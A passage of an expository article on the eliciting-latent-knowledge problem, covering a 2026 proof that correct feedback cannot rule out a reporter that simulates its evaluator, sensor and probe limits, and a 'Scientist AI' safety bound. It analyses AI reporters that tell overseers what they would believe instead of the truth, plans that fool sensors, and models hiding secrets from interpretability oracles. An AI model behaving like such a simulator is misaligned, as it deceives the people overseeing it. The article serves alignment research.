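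Christiano and colleagues could also start from a reporter that translates only some of the time. If the penalties counted heavily enough against pure simulation, the reporter with the lowest penalty might translate for some questions and use shortcuts for the rest, such as answering "yes" as soon as it is clear that people won't detect a theft. It would still give false answers, but it would contain the translator. They would then try to use imitative generalization to learn the translator and the shortcuts in a form that people can use separately, and answer questions with the translator alone. They consider it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to work this way. Imitative generalization would also have to produce something people can use, which may be less efficient than letting gradient descent build the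 same knowledge directly into a reporter.

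## A proof that correct feedback cannot rule out a simulated evaluator

Without an argument that simulation is more demanding than translation, trainers must rely mostly on their feedback on the reporter's answers. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that such feedback can't guarantee an honest reporter, even if every label in training is correct. Christiano and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion by describing counterexamples. The 2026 proof replaces the vault with a general model of an agent, its surroundings and its reward, so it doesn't depend on particular assumptions about how the predictor or the judge works.

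### The weather reporter

In one example, developers ask a weather-reporting AI about sunshine, which they never measure. Friedl and colleagues describe such cases with causal influence diagrams, a kind of Bayes net with three types of variable. Chance variables take their values according to fixed probabilities, the agent sets the decision variables, and the utility variables record its reward. An arrow into a decision variable means the agent sees the variable at the other end before it decides.

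Suppose the reporter sees a satellite image and the developers have only a rain gauge. The diagram then has six variables.

| Variable | Type | Arrows from | Can the developers observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Chance | None | Yes |
| Sunshine | Chance | Rain | No |
| Satellite image | Chance | Rain, sunshine | No |
| Question | Chance | None | Yes |
| Answer | Decision | Image, question | Yes |
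| Reward | Utility | Answer, question, rain | Yes |

A variable is observable if the developers can measure it and latent if they can't. Sunshine is latent here even if the reporter can infer from the image that the sky is clear. The developers can give a reward of 1 for a true answer about rain and 0 for a false one, but they can't do the same for sunshine because the reward can depend only on variables they observe.

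The developers can also change the conditions, for example by training on data from a rainy season. A training strategy consists of a reward, a procedure for collecting data under conditions the developers can arrange, and an algorithm that trains an agent on the data. An agent is robustly capable over a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each one. To solve ELK, a training strategy has to produce a robustly capable agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about latent variables.

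### When rewarding truth rewards honesty

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Suppose the image shows a thin haze and the reporter assigns a 70 percent probability to sunshine. The honest answer is then "sunny", but it will be false on three in ten such days.

Developers usually can't see what an agent believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. But if they can observe the variable they are asking about, rewarding true answers is enough. Suppose a true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0. A reporter that believes the chance of sun is 70 percent has an expected reward of 0.7 for "sunny" and 0.3 for "cloudy", so it does best by answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who relies on linesmen and whose calls are checked after the match by an infallible video review. If the linesmen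 are right 99 percent of the time, the referee does best by following them, and is still honest when they are wrong.

Truthfulness and honesty coincide completely when what the agent sees settles the answer and the agent is capable enough to have a good model of the world. The answer is settled if a correct model would give one value a probability of 1. Richens and Everitt had already shown that if an agent comes within δ of the best possible reward under a wide range of conditions, the errors in its model shrink in proportion to δ. For example, if an agent's error about sunshine is at most 20δ and δ is 0.02, the agent gives the true value a probability of at least 60 percent, so its best guess is correct.

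This result assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. This assumption is reasonable for a weather report but less so in the vault, where the answers determine which plans the owner carries out. The impossibility theorem doesn't need it.

Statisticians have long known how to reward honest forecasts with proper scoring rules. These rules base a forecaster's reward on the probabilities she states and what then happens, so she expects the highest reward when she states what she believes. But they require somebody to find out what happened, and nobody can do that for a latent variable. Friedl and colleagues also point out that, unlike a scoring rule, a solution to ELK has to produce an agent that stays honest when nobody is rewarding it.

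### Two agents with the same training reward

To train the reporter on questions about sunshine, the developers need someone to judge its answers. The theorem's evaluator sees some of the variables and picks the most probable answer:

E = the value y that maximizes P(Y = y | what the evaluator sees).

Y is the variable in question, and P comes from a correct model of the world. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise.

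Suppose the developers install a sunshine sensor for the evaluator to read. It works throughout training, so every verdict is correct. In colder weather, frost can jam it on "sunny". The reporter sees both the sensor and the satellite image, which always shows whether there are clouds.

The theorem applies to any evaluator that is right under all the training conditions but wrong under some others. If a training strategy is indifferent between the agents that earn full reward in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof compares two possible goals:

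- U is 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y, given what the agent sees, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict, and 0 otherwise.

It then goes through these steps:

1. Take one agent that is best at U under all conditions and another that is best at Ũ under all conditions. Both can have a correct model of the world, so neither is less capable than the other.
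2. Under the training conditions, whatever the agent sees, the most probable truth is also the most probable verdict. Any policy that is best for U is therefore best for Ũ, and both agents earn full reward.
3. The training algorithm has no grounds in the data for preferring either agent. Since the strategy is indifferent between them, it may produce the second.
4. Under some condition outside training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. There the first agent answers honestly, and the second gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

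The sensor example shows where the two agents differ. Suppose half the days in a cold region are sunny, and frost jams the sensor on four days in five, whether or not it is cloudy.

| Share of days | Sky | Sensor reads | Honest agent | Simulated evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| 10% | Cloudy, sensor working | Cloudy | Cloudy | Cloudy |
| 40% | Cloudy, sensor jammed | Sunny | Cloudy | Sunny |

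Even if the evaluator knows all these percentages, "sunny" is still its best guess when the sensor reads "sunny", because the chance of sunshine is then 50/90, or about 56 percent. That guess is wrong on 40 percent of all days. An agent that simulates the evaluator is wrong on the same days, although its satellite image clearly shows the clouds.

### When the evaluator's mistakes enter the training data

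If the developers extended training to the cold region, the honest agent would lose its reward on 40 percent of days, because the evaluator would mark "cloudy" as false. In a companion theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Including the frosty days with the evaluator's labels would therefore require a simulator, while leaving them out still permits one.

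A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, its best guess about the labeler's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The labeler who always answers "yes" about dim videos makes such mistakes. But suppose she answers "yes" for only 40 percent of the dim videos in which the diamond is gone, and nothing reveals which ones. An agent that has to give one definite answer still does best by saying "no", so these mistakes aren't learnable.

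Under log loss, a reporter that gave "yes" a 1 percent chance would lose about 2.7 bits per video, while one that gave it a 40 percent chance, matching how often the labeler says it, would lose about 0.97. Asking for definite answers removes the incentive to copy the labeler's occasional mistakes, but not the incentive to copy mistakes she makes more than half the time.

### Why a better judge is not enough

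The evaluator in the formula is better than any judge the vault's owner could hire. It has a correct model of the world and always finishes its reasoning, so more time or more science would not improve it. It goes wrong only because it lacks evidence. Friedl and colleagues call the assumption of such an evaluator overly optimistic.

The theorem also covers less perfect judges, because the proof requires only that the verdicts be right in training and wrong somewhere else. A judge who has learned the physics behind the memory attack makes fewer mistakes, but if that judge would still miss the alien regularity, and the training set contains no example of it, the proof still applies. With fewer mistakes, there are fewer cases in which a simulator does harm. To make the theorem stop applying by improving the judge, the owner would have to eliminate every mistake on the questions that matter,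 including mistakes under conditions that nobody has tried.

In the weather example, the evaluator and the reporter reach the same best guess if the evaluator sees exactly what the reporter sees, including the satellite image, and has a correct model of the conditions. The latent variable then no longer causes them to disagree. This remedy helps less in the vault example, where people already see the actions and the video but lack the knowledge to interpret them.

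Partial improvements to the evidence help less reliably. Suppose the developers add sensors of different designs, each of which jams at "sunny" on four days in five, independently of the others. The evaluator goes wrong only when it is cloudy and every sensor has jammed, which happens on 32 percent of days with two sensors, 16 percent with five and 5 percent with ten. Adding sensors makes these errors rarer, but the theorem still applies as long as all the sensors can jam at once.

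*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes when another sensor helps. It represents an observer by a partition, which groups together the situations that the observer can't tell apart. The first sensor puts sunny days and cloudy days with a jam in the same group. A new sensor helps only if it separates two situations that the existing sensors jointly fail to separate, so ten sensors that frost always jams at the same time are no better than one.

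Mahran also considers a model that can make one channel show any reading. Suppose the evaluator checks that all the readings are consistent, and the other channels are undisturbed. The model can then make one situation look like another only if every other channel gives the same reading in both. In the vault, a plan that controls the camera couldn't hide a theft if there were an undisturbed scale under the diamond. But a search over plans may find one that disturbs the scale too.

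### Testing the agent after training

If the developers accepted that training permits both agents and tried to tell them apart afterward, the evaluator would give the simulator the better grade in the cold region. Harder questions wouldn't help if the evaluator still couldn't see the clouds.

Mahran proves a general version of this limit. If an agent can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, it can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. It can do so using only the distinctions the evaluator draws. An agent that lacks one of those distinctions must give the same answer in two situations that the evaluator sees as different, so it fails if the test includes both and no answer is acceptable in both.

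Passing a test can therefore show that an agent makes certain distinctions, but not that it makes no others. The weather evaluator may learn that the reporter distinguishes "sunny" readings from "cloudy" ones, but it can't tell from the answers alone whether a reporter that says "sunny" on a frosty day has noticed the clouds. Mahran concludes that the ambiguity in ELK comes partly from the overseer, and that only a sharper evaluator can make behavioral tests establish more. This agrees with Friedl and colleagues, whose theorem concerns what training produces.

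### How much the impossibility covers

The theorem shows only that training can't guarantee an honest agent, and a strategy that produced one 999 times in 1,000 would still fall short of a guarantee. Friedl and colleagues derive the result from a more general lemma that training can't rule out any goal that earns the same reward as the intended one under all the training conditions and diverges later. By the same reasoning, a million correct sums with numbers below 1,000 can't guarantee that a network will add larger numbers correctly, because it might have learned to add only when both numbers are below 1,000. Developers would still reasonably expect many networks to learn addition, because the alternative is contrived. A human simulator is more worrying because it is a natural way to predict labels, but the theorem doesn't measure how natural it is.

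The theorem assumes that the strategy is indifferent, meaning that it could produce either agent, for all the developers know. The abstract sounds broader, since it describes an impossibility for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior. But an algorithm's inductive bias might favor honest agents. If the developers could prove that it did, the strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply.

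Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share the same variables, so the proof leaves out ontology mismatch. The weather reporter has a variable for sunshine, and the question is whether its answer reports that variable. If its model contained only thousands of numbers with no counterpart to "sunshine", it would be unclear what an honest answer was. The guarantee fails even though sharing variables makes the developers' task easier. A theory of honesty for mismatched models would need a new definition, because the present one refers to the value the agent considers most probable for the variable in question.

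The third restriction, to training strategies that depend only on behavior, does not exclude ARC's reporter. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state, but that state is just another observation, like the satellite image, and training rewards only the reporter's answers. The theorem also covers training that tells the agent who is judging it, as Harris and colleagues do, if the reward depends only on the answers. To fall outside this restriction, a training strategy has to use information about how the agent arrives at its answers. Penalties on a reporter's internal computation do this, and so could feedback from interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what a network represents.

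Such tools can also miss differences. Mahran shows that if a probe gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently. Identical readings don't prove that the model represents them the same way unless the probe preserves every difference in the representation. For example, a probe that reads only whether an ordinary viewer would think the diamond is missing gives 0 for both a safe plan and the memory attack.

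Activation oracles are a more flexible tool: language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how fine-tuning can leave these oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It uses models that rely on a secret word internally but have learned not to reveal it. This is a useful test because the researchers know the word and can check the oracle's answer. Nobody could make the same check for the alien regularity. An oracle trained only on questions that people can answer is also a reporter, and the theorem may apply to it.

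### A predictor that separates claims from facts

Ward, who worked on the impossibility proof, also coauthored *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that tries to avoid rewarding simulation. It describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish "the sun is shining" from "someone wrote that the sun is shining", and most text takes the second form. The system has to treat the truth of the claim as a separate, unobserved variable that may help explain why people made it.

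This lets the developers ask about the sky instead of the evaluator. It also creates an incentive in training to keep the two separate, because sunshine can explain a sensor reading, a diary entry and a solar panel's output all at once, while a rule about one sensor explains only that sensor. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will tend to favor explanations based on such shared causes, and that the meaning of factual statements will carry over to new subjects, but they say both assumptions need testing. The assumptions seem more plausible for sunshine, which leaves many independent traces, than for a theft whose traces all pass through corrupted sensors.

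They acknowledge that the design doesn't fully resolve ELK, because the system might have beliefs that it can't put into words. But they argue that safety doesn't require a full solution. For a given kind of harm, they prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, under the distribution from which training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

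This argument is more convincing for a scheming predictor than for a human simulator. A human simulator follows a single rule, "give the probability that a person would give after seeing the sensors", which underestimates the harm of every plan that fools people. Its errors are coordinated because they all come from that rule, so such predictors may be far more common than a count of separate mistakes would suggest. The Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid rewarding this rule, but the bound is reassuring only if the rule is also rare among the predictors that fit the data.
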